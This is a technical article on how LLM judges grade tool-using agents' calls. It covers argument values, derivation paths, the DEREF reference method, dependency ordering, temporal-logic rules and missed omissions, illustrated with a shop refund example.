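| Completeness | Are all required parameters present? | yes |
| Name accuracy | Do the parameter names match the schema exactly? | yes |
| Value accuracy | Are the values correct and based on the request or earlier returns? | rarely |
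| Type compliance | Do the values have the declared types? | yes |
| Format compliance | Do the values follow the expected formats? | if the schema declares them |
| Relevancy | Are there extra parameters that the schema lacks? | yes |

Microsoft's documentation for *agent evaluators* has a similar list, but a call either passes or fails. The list also has separate checks for whether a value is grounded and whether it is appropriate. The lampshade's number seems to be grounded, since `get_order` returned it, but not appropriate.

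Agent Seer's final argument score is the average of the six scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plain average would be very lenient, because refunding the lampshade is wrong only in value accuracy and would score 0.83 even if the judge gave that part a zero. The judge's prompt therefore has a cascading rule. If a parameter name is wrong or a required parameter is missing, the scores for value, type and format also drop to nearly zero. A wrong value lowers the scores for type, format and relevancy in the same way. The lampshade call then keeps only its marks for completeness and names, and scores about 0.33.

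The rule makes sense for a misnamed parameter, because a value that never reaches its parameter can't have the right type. It makes less sense for a wrong value. The lampshade's number is a string, as the schema requires, so a type score near zero is false and would lead a developer to look for the wrong bug. An evaluator could avoid this by leaving the six findings unchanged and applying the penalty afterwards in code.

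It is also uncertain how often the rule took effect. Agent Seer mainly tested generated material. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote test scenarios from the tool declarations of seven servers, including the calls an agent should make, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged those calls. Value accuracy was below full marks in 240 of the 391 records, but type compliance was below full marks in only 46, so the rule can have taken effect in at most 46 records. In the others with value faults, the faults may have been too mild, since the rule applies only when value accuracy is 3 or lower, or the judge may have failed to apply it.

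Arguments were the weakest part of the generated calls. Only 42% of records had a perfect argument score, compared with 77% for the choice of tools and 98% for whether a tool was needed. Value accuracy was the lowest of the six scores in 223 records, relevancy in 44 and name accuracy in 11. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the same records, it found faulty values in 252 of them, compared with 240 for the first judge. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to Google's models, but nobody compared either judge with human graders.

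Argument values go wrong most often where a schema gives the model many choices. The Git server's tools averaged 11.2 parameters each, 95% of them optional, and scored 0.780 for arguments, while the Redis server's tools averaged 2.1 parameters and scored 0.952. Seven of the Git tools have a parameter called `ref`, which means the starting point in one tool, the thing to compare against in another, and the object to display in a third.

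A subtler fault appeared in calls to Redis's `set` tool, which has an optional expiry time. The generated calls often left it out even when the scenario implied that the data should expire. The judge marked this down under completeness, although completeness is defined to cover only required parameters. A request can make a parameter necessary even when the schema lists it as optional. For example, if the lamp's owner had asked for store credit, a refund call without the optional `method` parameter would pass every schema check but send the money to the wrong place.

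### When the user leaves a value out

Suppose the customer had written only "refund the damaged item in order 5512". The order contains a lamp and a lampshade, so the request doesn't determine `item_id`. The judge has to grade how the agent handled the ambiguity.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which runs existing agent benchmarks under a common set-up, includes a judge prompt for Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tasks in which the user's instruction lacks a required value. Under this prompt, the agent passes if it asks the user, uses a reasonable default, infers the value correctly from the conversation, or explains what is missing and why it can't go on. In the refund task, asking "the lamp or the lampshade?" would pass, as would refunding the lamp if the customer had mentioned earlier that it arrived with a cracked base.

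The prompt also lists four failures: inventing a value with no basis in the context, silently assuming a critical value, inferring the wrong value, and making the call without the parameter. An agent would fail if it made up item 5512-3, or if it refunded the lamp without comment because customers usually complain about lamps.

The same act can count as a "reasonable default" or a "silent assumption", depending on what "critical" means, and the prompt doesn't define it. One sensible reading is that a value is critical if getting it wrong would be harmful or hard to undo. Under that reading, paying the refund to the original card is a reasonable default, while choosing which item to refund is a silent assumption.

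Such rules are easy to get wrong, and a companion prompt for testing whether the agent picked relevant tools and truthful arguments contradicts itself. Its rubric permits defaults and obvious inferences, such as a limit of five when the user asks for the "top 5". But its closing instructions require the judge to check whether the user explicitly stated each argument's value and to fail the run at once if not, so a judge that follows them will fail runs over arguments that the rubric allows.

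Zhu and colleagues compared their default judge, Gemini-3-Flash, with human labels on 300 runs and found almost perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). But the runs came from all their benchmarks, so the figure doesn't measure how well this particular prompt works.

Some invented parameter values are easy to spot. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The agent assumes Apple and adds it. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the agent adds that too but leaves Apple on the list. The agent should have asked which company the user meant before making any call.

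A judge that checks for fabricated values also has to avoid flagging legitimate ones. The judge prompt in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, limits the "fabricated" label to values the judge can't trace to any legitimate source. These sources include the user's words, an earlier tool's return, a standard conversion, simple arithmetic, and an entitlement that follows from policy. For tools that change records, a fabricated value counts as a serious fault even if the call succeeds.

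This is a good rule, but it assumes that the judge can find the source.

### Five sources of a correct value

A judge often can't tell whether a value the agent passed came from an earlier tool result. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user hiring a car at Perth Airport. The agent searched for cars and correctly passed on the ID of one of them. The search returned 8,560 characters of text, and the ID appeared after character 2,900, but the judge's prompt included only the first 1,000 characters. All four judges tested rejected the ID.

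Shortening the trace like this is normal practice. For example, OpenAI's software kit for agents offers a trimmer that cuts long tool outputs from before the last two turns. To measure how shortening affects judging, Ma and colleagues sorted values into "derivation paths" by how they relate to the text, assigning each value to the first path that matches.

| Path | Where the value comes from | In the refund task |
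|---|---|---|
| Visible | the conversation, as the judge sees it | order number 5512, which the customer typed |
| History-only | the full history, but not the part the judge sees | an item number beyond the cut in a long return |
| Format | the history, in a different form | "3 March 2026" as `2026-03-03` |
| Default | the schema | `original_payment` |
| No-source | no matching text, often an inference | `store_credit`, from "put it towards my next order" |

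Wrong values have paths too, because the sorting depends only on matching text. The lampshade's number is visible, for instance.

The judge receives one argument at a time and gives a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the value is correct. Judges use this scale very differently. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B had to accept anything above 0.002 to approve 80% of correct arguments, while another judge reached 80% at 0.631. Ma and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold, τ, for each judge and benchmark, at the score where it accepts 80% of all correct arguments. Then they compared acceptance across paths:

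`Gap_τ(path) = A_τ(visible) − A_τ(path)`

A_τ is the share of a path's correct values that the judge accepts. On one benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 86.6% of correct visible values and 50.5% of correct defaults, so its gap for defaults was 36.0 points. A gap of zero would mean the judge accepts correct values at the same rate wherever they come from.

### How large the gap is

The measurements cover three benchmarks. FC-RewardBench has 630 single requests, each with a correct call and a wrong one that a real model made. ComplexFuncBench has tasks with many steps and long tool returns, and its 644 wrong calls come from runs by 30 models. For FinTrace, a set of financial queries, Ma and colleagues made 2,334 wrong calls by changing one argument in each correct call.

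Two of the seven judges, CLM and Jev, are dedicated scoring models that return a probability instead of text. The other five are open language models. The table shows the gap in percentage points for the most important path on each benchmark.

| Judge | Defaults (FC-RewardBench) | Source cut or dropped (ComplexFuncBench) | No source (FinTrace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.9 | 66.6 | 28.3 |
| Jev | 20.3 | 59.4 | 27.5 |
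| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 76.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4 | 74.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.0 | 57.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5 | 80.5 | 32.5 |

The middle column is the largest and the least surprising, since the judge never saw where the value came from. It is more surprising that judges accepted correct defaults far less often than values the user had typed, because the FC-RewardBench prompts were complete and listed each default in the parameter description right above the value.

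Defaults were not wrong often enough on this benchmark to justify doubting them, since 77% were correct, compared with 75% of visible values. Error rates also don't explain the doubts about cut values on ComplexFuncBench. They may partly explain the doubts on FinTrace, where only 45% of the values without a source were correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones, so some of those doubts were justified.

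The gap for defaults is based on 185 correct values and depends on the threshold. When Ma and colleagues let five of the judges accept 90% of correct arguments instead of 80%, the judges' gaps for defaults fell to between 3.5 and 26.3 points. On the other two benchmarks, every gap the researchers retested remained clear. Larger models didn't consistently do better. Of the three Qwen judges, the largest had the smallest gap for cut values and the biggest for defaults.

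These errors matter more when an evaluator judges the whole call. The natural rule is to fail a call if any argument looks wrong, so the lowest-scored argument decides the result. Some correct ComplexFuncBench calls mixed values whose source the judge could see with values whose source it couldn't. In those calls, the lowest-scored argument was one with an unseen source in 70% to 95% of cases, depending on the judge, compared with 49% expected by chance. So when a judge following this rule fails a correct call, it is usually because of an argument whose source it couldn't see.

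### Moving the right value out of sight

A judge that rejects a value whose source is hidden may just be cautious. To test this, Ma and colleagues took 257 correct values from FC-RewardBench and moved each one from the user's request into the return of an added, earlier call. The return lists eight entries, and the rewritten request identifies the right one by an attribute that no other entry has. The right entry comes second in one version, where the judge can see it, and last in the other, where the 1,000-character cut hides it. A wrong entry comes first in both versions.

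Four judges were scored by AUROC, the percentage chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. The judges scored between 91.9 and 99.9 when the right entry was shown and between 39.8 and 49.0 when it was hidden.

A judge that only lacked information should have scored about 50. When the right value was compared only with the wrong value at the top of the list, the judges scored between 26.7 and 39.9, so they usually preferred the visible wrong value to the right one, which they couldn't see. They had grounds to reject the wrong value, because its entry lacked the attribute the user had named in the request.

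Showing the judge the whole history mostly fixed this. The three judges that could process it scored at least 98.4 on the hidden version, and their gaps for cut values on ComplexFuncBench shrank by 37.5 to 62.8 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Evaluators who can use the longer prompt should leave tool returns uncut. The extra text did not help with values that match no part of the history, and it made Qwen3-8B distinctly worse at judging them.

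Searching the trace for the proposed value and showing the judge the matching passages can mislead it, because a wrong value may also appear in the trace. For 59 wrong values from ComplexFuncBench, such passages led CLM, Jev and Qwen3-8B to accept between 28 and 49 each. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only 2, so a stronger judge may be harder to mislead. In the refund run, the search would find the lampshade's number in the output of `get_order`, but that match doesn't show that the number is the right one for the call.

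### Writing the expected value first

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called DEREF, short for "derived reference". Before the judge sees the call, a separate model reads the entire history and the schema. It is shown which tool the agent called but not what values the agent supplied. For each parameter, it writes up to three sentences stating what the value should be and where it comes from, or that the context doesn't determine it. This text goes into the judge's usual prompt, and the judge scores the agent's value as before.

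The writer in the main tests was Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows each judge's AUROC without the reference and with it.

| Judge | FC-RewardBench | ComplexFuncBench | FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 72.5 → 89.6 | 63.4 → 85.6 | 83.4 → 89.1 |
| Jev | 90.8 → 93.3 | 75.0 → 88.7 | 89.1 → 93.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.8 → 89.5 | 66.8 → 83.1 | 85.2 → 92.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.0 → 93.4 | 78.9 → 95.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 |

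Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also improved on all three benchmarks, by 8.8 to 20.8 points. On the relocation test with the right entry hidden, the scores of the four judges in the table rose to at least 98.4.

Some of this gain comes from giving a small judge a larger model's interpretation. But Qwen3.8-27B also improved with a reference it had written itself. It scored 90.3 when it judged the ComplexFuncBench arguments directly, with the full history and reasoning. With the reference and the shortened history, it scored 95.1 without reasoning at the judging step. So working out the expected value separately seems to help beyond the effect of extra text and reasoning.

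The reference helps the judge recognize correct default values. One request asked for details of a man's internships without naming any organization, so the parameter for the organization's name should have kept its default, "Not specified". Qwen3.8-27B gave this correct value a score of 0.18. Repeating the default in the prompt and pointing out that the request contained none of the related words did not change the score. With the reference, which stated that the default applies because the user named no organization, the score rose to 0.99. Across all 185 correct defaults, the model's gap fell from 36.0 to 12.1 points.

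DEREF doesn't remove the problem entirely. On ComplexFuncBench, gaps of 26 to 38 points remained for cut values, and on FinTrace, the gap for values without a source hardly changed. RevisEval, an older method that has a model rewrite the proposed call and gives the judge the result, did nearly as well on average. With Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, it scored slightly higher than DEREF on two benchmarks, though not significantly.

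RevisEval's writer is shown the agent's answer and may copy it. On ComplexFuncBench, it kept the agent's wrong value in 17.0% of cases, while DEREF's writer, which is not shown that value, arrived at it in 1.1%. When Ma and colleagues showed DEREF's writer the agent's value, the average result improved on ComplexFuncBench but worsened on the other two benchmarks, so the case for hiding the value is good but not overwhelming.

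In a staged evaluation, this would add a step before the judge receives the calls. For the refund, a model would read the request and the return from `get_order`, and write that `item_id` should be 5512-1 because the customer asked about the lamp. If the customer had only mentioned "the damaged item", the model should write that the context doesn't determine the value. That would indicate to the judge that the agent should have asked. The prompt should include the explanation along with the value. When Ma and colleagues reduced each reference to the bare value that a simple program could extract, Qwen3.8-27B lost 22.4 points on the ComplexFuncBench arguments for which the program found no value.

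### When the reference is wrong

A judge that relies on a reference will also follow a bad one. Ma and colleagues took references that named the correct value and changed only that value to a wrong one. On FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench, the four judges then accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. The effect on wrong values was weaker on FinTrace, whose artificial errors were easier to spot.

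In one case, a user wanted an alarm for 5 in the afternoon. The correct argument was 17:00, and the agent's wrong call had 15:00. With the original reference, all four judges accepted 17:00 and rejected 15:00. With the altered reference, all four accepted 15:00 and rejected 17:00, even though it still quoted the user's words "5 in the afternoon", which was enough to reveal the contradiction. A complete reversal like this was rare, occurring in 14 of 749 arguments. This habit of following the reference, called anchoring, can also occur when the reference is an expected sequence of calls.

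Wrong references also occur when no one has planted them. On FC-RewardBench, DEREF's writer gave the agent's wrong value as the expected one in 8.2% of the cases where the agent was wrong. Two models can misread a request in the same way even if one can't see the other's answer. If the writer also took "lamp" to mean the lampshade, the judge would probably approve the refund. A tool return could also contain text written to mislead the writer.

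For these reasons, Ma and colleagues treat DEREF as an aid to review. They advise keeping each reference with the score it produced, so that a person can see why the judge accepted a value. They also advise sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge.

They did not test a general-purpose frontier model as a judge. Their largest language model had 27 billion parameters, far below the best systems of late 2026, and it was already much harder to mislead with irrelevant passages than the smaller models. A frontier judge might work out a default or an inference without being told, but it would still lack an item number that had been cut from its prompt.

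## Checking dependencies between calls

A call can have the right tool and arguments and still be wrong because the agent made it too early. If the shop's agent refunds the lamp before running the policy check, every value in the refund call is correct, and a grader that reads only that call will pass it. To catch the error, the grader has to compare the call with what came before it.

### Three kinds of dependency

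A call can depend on an earlier one for data, for permission, or because a procedure prescribes the order.

| Kind | In the refund task | Where someone can declare it | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | `issue_refund` needs an item number from `get_order` | a list of which output fills which parameter | an earlier return contains the value |
| Permission | `issue_refund` needs approval from `check_refund_policy` | the agent's rules, or a list of prerequisites | an earlier check approved the same item |
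| Procedure | `send_email` comes after `issue_refund` | the agent's instructions, or the user's request | the refund succeeded at an earlier step |

For a data dependency, having the right value matters more than calling a particular tool. If the customer had included the lamp's item number in the request, the agent could have skipped `get_order`, and a grader shouldn't penalize it for doing so. The customer can't supply permission in the same way, because claiming that a refund is allowed doesn't approve it. When a procedure sets the order of calls, the agent must follow that order even if it doesn't affect the result.

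In all three cases, "earlier" has to mean that the result had already arrived. Agents can write several calls in one message, before they see any results. If the policy check and the refund are in the same message, the agent couldn't have read the check's result before requesting the refund, even if the check is listed first. The grader should therefore compare the step where the check's result arrived with the step where the agent wrote the refund call.

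### When nobody declared the dependency

When a judge has to infer the dependencies between calls, data dependencies are the easiest because they leave evidence in the trace. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, reconstruct them in two steps. Code first finds argument values that also appear in an earlier call's return. An LLM judge then decides whether the agent got each value from that return or already knew it, for instance from the user. Text matching alone produces too many false links because dates and common identifiers often recur by coincidence.

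Another approach is to infer dependencies from the schemas before any run. *ParaAgent* (2026) did this for a library of 50,011 tools. Three language models voted on whether one tool depends on another, and a fourth broke ties. This produced 43,087 "hard" links, where the later tool requires a value or state that the earlier one produces, and 104,416 "soft" links, where the order is optional and varies with the task. In 5,258 pairs of tools, the links ran in both directions. That is reasonable for a map of which tools can supply input to others, but if a grader treated both directions as requirements, no run could satisfy them. Only hard links should lead to errors, and only if the agent had no other source for the value.

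Permission dependencies are harder to infer because no value needs to pass from the check to the later call. Searching the trace for matching text won't reveal that a refund needs approval. The judge has to find the rule in the agent's instructions or a tool's description, and it should quote the rule when it reports a violation. If neither mentions a check, skipping one is not a violation, even if a check would have been sensible.

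Procedures usually exist only as text. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark in which user requests include constraints, a language model converts phrases such as "call X first, then Y" into ordered lists of tools. It must return an empty list if the text contains no clear order. This matters because people list things in some order even when they don't care about the order. For example, a customer who asks for a refund and a change of address will probably accept them in either order.

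### Why the required order is usually partial

Dependencies between calls usually produce a partial order, in which some calls must come before others and the rest can happen in any sequence. They rarely produce a total order, which fixes the place of every call.

An example from Verma and colleagues shows how much this matters for grading. A user spent $184.73 in one purchase and wants to know how unusual that is compared with a normal day of about five transactions and $312.50. One tool measures how unusual the timing is, another measures how unusual the amount is, and a third combines the two results into one score. Two independent branches meet in one call, a shape called a fan-in. The reference lists the calls in the order timing, amount, combination, while Llama-3.3-70B wrote amount, timing, combination.

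The deterministic scorer compares the sequences position by position. Only the last call is in the expected place, so it gives 1/3, or 0.33. The LLM judge, QwQ-32B, gave 1.0 both with and without the reference, on the grounds that the agent computed the individual deviations before combining them. Verma and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The position score seems harder to defend, since their own task description says the first two calls are independent. Swapping them is not an error unless the user or the operator asked for a particular order.

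### Scoring the graph instead of the positions

The alternative is to list the pairs of calls whose order matters and count how many the agent got right. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, use this rule to evaluate models that choose tools for robots. For one run, it amounts to:

`order score = required pairs in the right order / all required pairs`

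The fan-in has two required pairs, timing before combination and amount before combination. Llama's sequence satisfies both, so it scores 2/2, or 1.0. Applying both scoring rules to other possible sequences shows where the position score is wrong.

| Sequence of calls | Position score | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
| timing, amount, combination | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| amount, timing, combination | 0.33 | 1.00 |
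| timing, combination, amount | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| extra lookup, timing, amount, combination | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A harmless swap gets a position score of 0.33, and so does a run that combined the results before one of them existed. One extra lookup at the start lowers the position score to zero, because every later call moves down one place. The lookup doesn't affect the graph score, and a grader can report it separately as redundant.

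Checking only adjacent calls doesn't work either. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for planning tool use, reports the share of adjacent calls that are linked in the tool graph. That suits a chain, where each call feeds the next, but in the fan-in, timing and amount aren't linked to each other, so even the reference sequence would score only 0.5.

The rule from Zhou and colleagues needs two changes for staged grading. It counts a pair as violated if either call is missing. The order stage should instead count only pairs whose later call took place, and leave the rest to the stage that checks for missing calls. The order stage should also match individual calls instead of tool names. An agent that refunds two items needs two approvals, so a single approval at the start of the run shouldn't cover both.

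Llama wrote its whole plan before any call ran, so its third call used numbered placeholders for the outputs of earlier calls instead of real results. The grader must check where each placeholder points. The judge prompt in *ToolLIFT* (2026) requires each one to point to the same earlier tool as in the reference. Swapping calls 1 and 2 can therefore cause an error, because "the output of call 2" would then refer to a different tool's output.

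An LLM judge can also miss a dependency between calls. In another case from Verma and colleagues, a user asked whether a cloud bill would exceed the budget, and one of the agent's two calls needed a predicted trend that neither the request nor an earlier call supplied. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the missing input when it judged without the reference, but with the reference in its prompt, it gave full marks for sequence on the grounds that the two calls were independent. A judge should have to identify the source of each input before it classifies two calls as independent.

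### How one wrong value spreads

Suppose the agent confuses the lampshade with the lamp at the start but is otherwise careful. It checks the policy for the lampshade, receives approval, refunds the lampshade and sends an email confirming that refund. Three of its four calls are wrong because of that one mistake. The agent in the original run skipped the policy check and the email, so it made only one wrong call, and a grader that counts wrong calls would rank it above the careful agent.

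*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) presents FuncBenchGen, a test built to study this kind of chain. It generates functions with meaningless names, each of which takes some variables and returns one. The agent must find the value of a target variable by calling the functions in a workable order. It receives the function descriptions and some starting values but not the graph of dependencies, which it has to infer from the variables' types. If it passes a wrong value, the function returns a random wrong number instead of an error message, so the agent can pass that number to the next function without any sign that something is wrong.

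GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions, 38.2% of those that needed ten, and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. Its success also depended on the shape of the graph. With ten functions, it succeeded about 90% of the time when nine of them fed directly into the last, but less than 30% when the longest chain had between four and eight links.

Code ran four checks in order on each faulty call and sorted the call by the first check it failed: whether the function exists, whether the number of inputs is right, whether each value was already available to the agent, and whether the values are correct. The table shows three of the seven models.

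| First check that failed | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function doesn't exist | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong number of inputs | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Value not yet known | 79.6% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
| Incorrect value | 20.4% | 28.3% | 26.8% |

A schema check would catch almost none of these faults. In most cases, the agent made a call before it had the data the call needed. In the rest, it used a wrong value for a variable that was already known. In one run, GPT-5 obtained the right value on its fifth call, then called an irrelevant function on its seventh and passed that function's output to the ninth call instead. In another, it never called two required functions and tried to compute the target from unrelated values, so a coverage gap caused the correctness errors. The percentages are based on calls, so one early mistake can add several faults to the total.

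Maekawa and colleagues then had every function return a list of all the values found so far along with its own output. The list contained nothing new and even included wrong values from earlier mistakes, but GPT-5's success rate still rose from 62.5% to 81.3% on tasks with five required functions. So GPT-5 often failed because it lost track of values it had already seen. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or got slightly worse. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep better track. Code could give a judge a similar list of each value, the step that produced it and the steps that used it, so the judge wouldn't have to search a long trace.

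### Separating the first error from its consequences

FuncBenchGen shows that wrong values travel along chains of calls, but it doesn't measure how much a single wrong value affects the final answer. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* measured this by running the same task twice with the same model. In one run, the software intercepted the agent's first tool call and changed one argument to another valid value, such as London to Manchester, and in the other it changed nothing. Over 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the change raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%, the 22-point increase mentioned earlier.

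Agents often failed to recover from the change. Of the 516 tasks they got right without it, they got 286 wrong with it. In 157 of those 286 runs, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, although the returned data concerned the wrong city or patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash was hardly affected, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because it executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and so there was usually no call to corrupt.

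Comparing final answers with a reference missed most of the damage. On the same pairs, a panel of three LLM judges found an increase of only 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The judges' references were descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which didn't give the correct temperature, and the panel already marked 67.2% of the unaltered runs wrong. Better references might have helped a lot, so the result is weaker evidence against judges that read the calls themselves.

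Earlier versions of the study tried to trace the error stage by stage through each run. The current version withdraws that analysis because the scoring code counted a run as affected only if its final answer had failed, so every affected run ended in failure by definition. A grader can make the same mistake if it attributes a bad ending to an early error without evidence from the calls in between linking the two.

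For a single trace, a grader can look for that evidence as follows:

1. Find the earliest step where a wrong value appears, and check whether the agent chose it or a tool returned it.
2. Follow the value forward. If a later call copies it, or uses something a tool computed from it, mark that call as a consequence.
3. Report a later call as a new error only if it has a separate fault, or if the agent had meanwhile received clear evidence that the value was wrong.

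For the careful agent, this gives one error, choosing the lampshade at the policy check, and two consequences. If the policy check's output had included "lampshade, undamaged" and the agent had continued anyway, ignoring that warning would be a second error. The refund still deserves attention as the most expensive consequence, so a report should list the consequences instead of deleting them.

Code can trace copied values, but it can't easily trace a wrong number that the agent has rounded or mentioned in a summary, so a judge has to do that. The judge's trace is still a hypothesis about what caused the later errors. If the tools are simulated, an evaluator can test it by correcting the first error, rerunning the agent from that point and checking whether the later errors disappear.

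### TRAJECT-Bench's measures of order

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 5,670 requests with 1,228 tools. Some tasks need independent calls, and others need a chain of dependent calls. The chains come from a graph that links two tools when the output of one can serve as an input to the other. The benchmark also records which output fills which parameter at each link in a chain.

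The scores use only part of this information. Exact match checks whether the agent's tools are the same as the reference's, ignoring arguments. Inclusion is the share of the reference's tools that the agent called, and usage checks the arguments. For the fourth score, an LLM judge, Claude 4, rates how well the calls could answer the request, and it does so without seeing a reference. He and colleagues list "dependency/order satisfaction" among their diagnostics but report no separate score for it. An agent that breaks a dependency presumably loses points on exact match, as would an agent that calls a wrong tool.

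Most models did worse on chains than on plainly worded requests for independent calls. Exact match fell from 0.851 to 0.807 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.676 to 0.583 for Claude 3.7, though it rose slightly for Kimi K2. He et al. attribute the difference to dependencies between steps. That is plausible, but the two groups of tasks also use different combinations of tools, and exact match doesn't distinguish a wrong tool from a wrong order. Across models, the judge's scores rise and fall with exact match, but this doesn't show that the judge detects a broken dependency in a particular run.

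The benchmark also doesn't test the hard case, partial orders, because it includes only independent sets of calls, which have no required order, and chains, which have exactly one. He et al. leave other shapes, which would include the fan-in, to future work.

### Checking procedures with formal rules

Formal rules can express a partial order directly. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adapts linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what happens before, after or until something else. An evaluator writes the rules once, and code checks them against any trace.

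The simplest ordering rule for the refund would be `Before(check_refund_policy, issue_refund)`. It compares the first call to each tool and fails if either is missing. That makes it too crude here. It would pass an agent that checked the lamp and refunded the lampshade, and it would fail one that checked the policy, got a refusal and rightly paid nothing. A better rule covers each refunded item separately:

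`for every refunded item x: (not refund(x)) W approved(x)`

The `W` stands for "weak until". The rule forbids refunding an item until a policy check has approved it. The evaluator would define `refund(x)` and `approved(x)` as small tests of a single call and its return. A run without refunds passes, but the original run fails because no policy check approved the lampshade before its refund.

Code can apply some rules while the agent is still working. It can block an unapproved refund before the money goes out, because nothing that happens later could make that call acceptable. If a rule requires an email after every refund, code can't report a violation until the run ends, because the agent might still send one. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked calls that broke a rule and warned the agent, average compliance rose for five of seven models and fell slightly for the other two, which were among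 the more compliant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 0.596 to 0.867.

The tests used arithmetic tools with names like `tool_a` and procedures of 2 to 50 calls. Without blocking, all seven models did worst on order. They passed 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall sequence, compared with 74% to 100% of the checks on arguments taken from the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 15.3% of the sequence checks, yet 94.4% of its final answers were correct.

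Elkoussy and Perez attribute many such violations to shortcuts, such as making several calls at once instead of one after another. But their sequence rule requires every call in the order of one recorded solution, which is a total order like the reference in the fan-in example. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also passed 96.1% of the checks on exact arguments, so many of its violations probably didn't affect the result. They may still breach the stated procedure, but they aren't evidence that the agent lacked the data it needed. Rules based on the dependencies between calls would distinguish breaches of procedure from calls made without the necessary data.

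### The comparison with an LLM judge

Elkoussy and Perez also compared one of their rules with an LLM judge, but that rule checked the final answer, not the order of calls. Agents answered questions about where functions and classes are defined in 16 Python projects. The rule required every identifier, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the question, trace and answer, and decided whether the trace supported every factual claim in the answer.

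The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of traces, but two graders who accepted answers at random at those rates would agree on about 75%, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.09.

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. But their percentages imply that only about two in five of the answers the judge accepted had also passed the rule. If passing were necessary, all of them would have. Without human labels, there is no way to tell whether the rule or the judge was right more often. The comparison also doesn't test how well a judge would check whether one call came before another.

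### What formal rules can and cannot express

Rules of this kind can require or forbid a call, count calls, compare arguments and returns, set the order of calls, and apply a condition to every item in a list. They can check all three kinds of dependency, provided someone has written the dependency down. Writing the rules takes expertise, but it is worth the effort for a requirement as definite as "approval before refund", because code reliably catches violations even in a long trace.

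The rules can still miss errors of meaning. If the agent checks the lampshade, gets approval and refunds the lampshade, the refund rule passes even if the customer meant a different item. An evaluator can add custom tests, but a test that interprets the customer's words would need a language model. Elkoussy and Perez list further limits. Their current rules don't cover timing, privacy or coordination between agents, and the logic can't express properties that require comparing several runs. The rules are also fixed before the run, so they can't adapt when a tool's output changes the procedure.

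A rule about every item in a list also passes if the list is empty. In the Python experiment, an agent that refused to answer satisfied the rule about supported claims because it had made none. In the shop, an agent that never issues a refund satisfies every rule about how to issue one. To catch that agent, the evaluator needs a rule that requires the refund, and somebody must first work out from the customer's request that a refund was due.

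## Finding what the agent left out

To find an omission, a judge needs a list of what should have happened, because the trace doesn't record calls the agent never made.

### Why judges overlook omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this difficulty on notes of medical consultations. They removed one fact from some notes, added or altered one in others, and counted how often an LLM judge scored the flawed note below the intact version. Guessing would give a rate of 0.50. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically didn't make the judges usable for detecting omissions.

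The weakness also appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and an edited copy and asked which parts the copy lacked. Fox and colleagues report that models found insertions with F1 scores of 86.2% to 99.5%, but their scores fell by 56.9% on average for omissions. Grading a trace is harder because there is no complete original to compare it with.

The judge did better when it first listed the facts that the consultation established, then checked whether the note contained each one. A system that used separate model calls for this procedure caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost per note. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list and the rest to giving a separate verdict on each fact.

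Both methods still missed most omissions. Omissions should be easier to find in tool traces than in medical notes in one way, since every call has a name and code can confirm that `send_email` never appears. It is harder to know that the agent should have called it.

### Four sources for the list

| Source | Entry for the refund task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calls | `send_email`, after `issue_refund` | faults other valid routes |
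| Claims the answer must contain | "The lamp's price is on its way back to you" | accepts a false report |
| Written subgoals | "Agent should email the customer after refunding the lamp" | lacks whatever the writer forgot |
| Requirements the judge infers | an email, quoting the customer's words | repeats the judge's misreadings |

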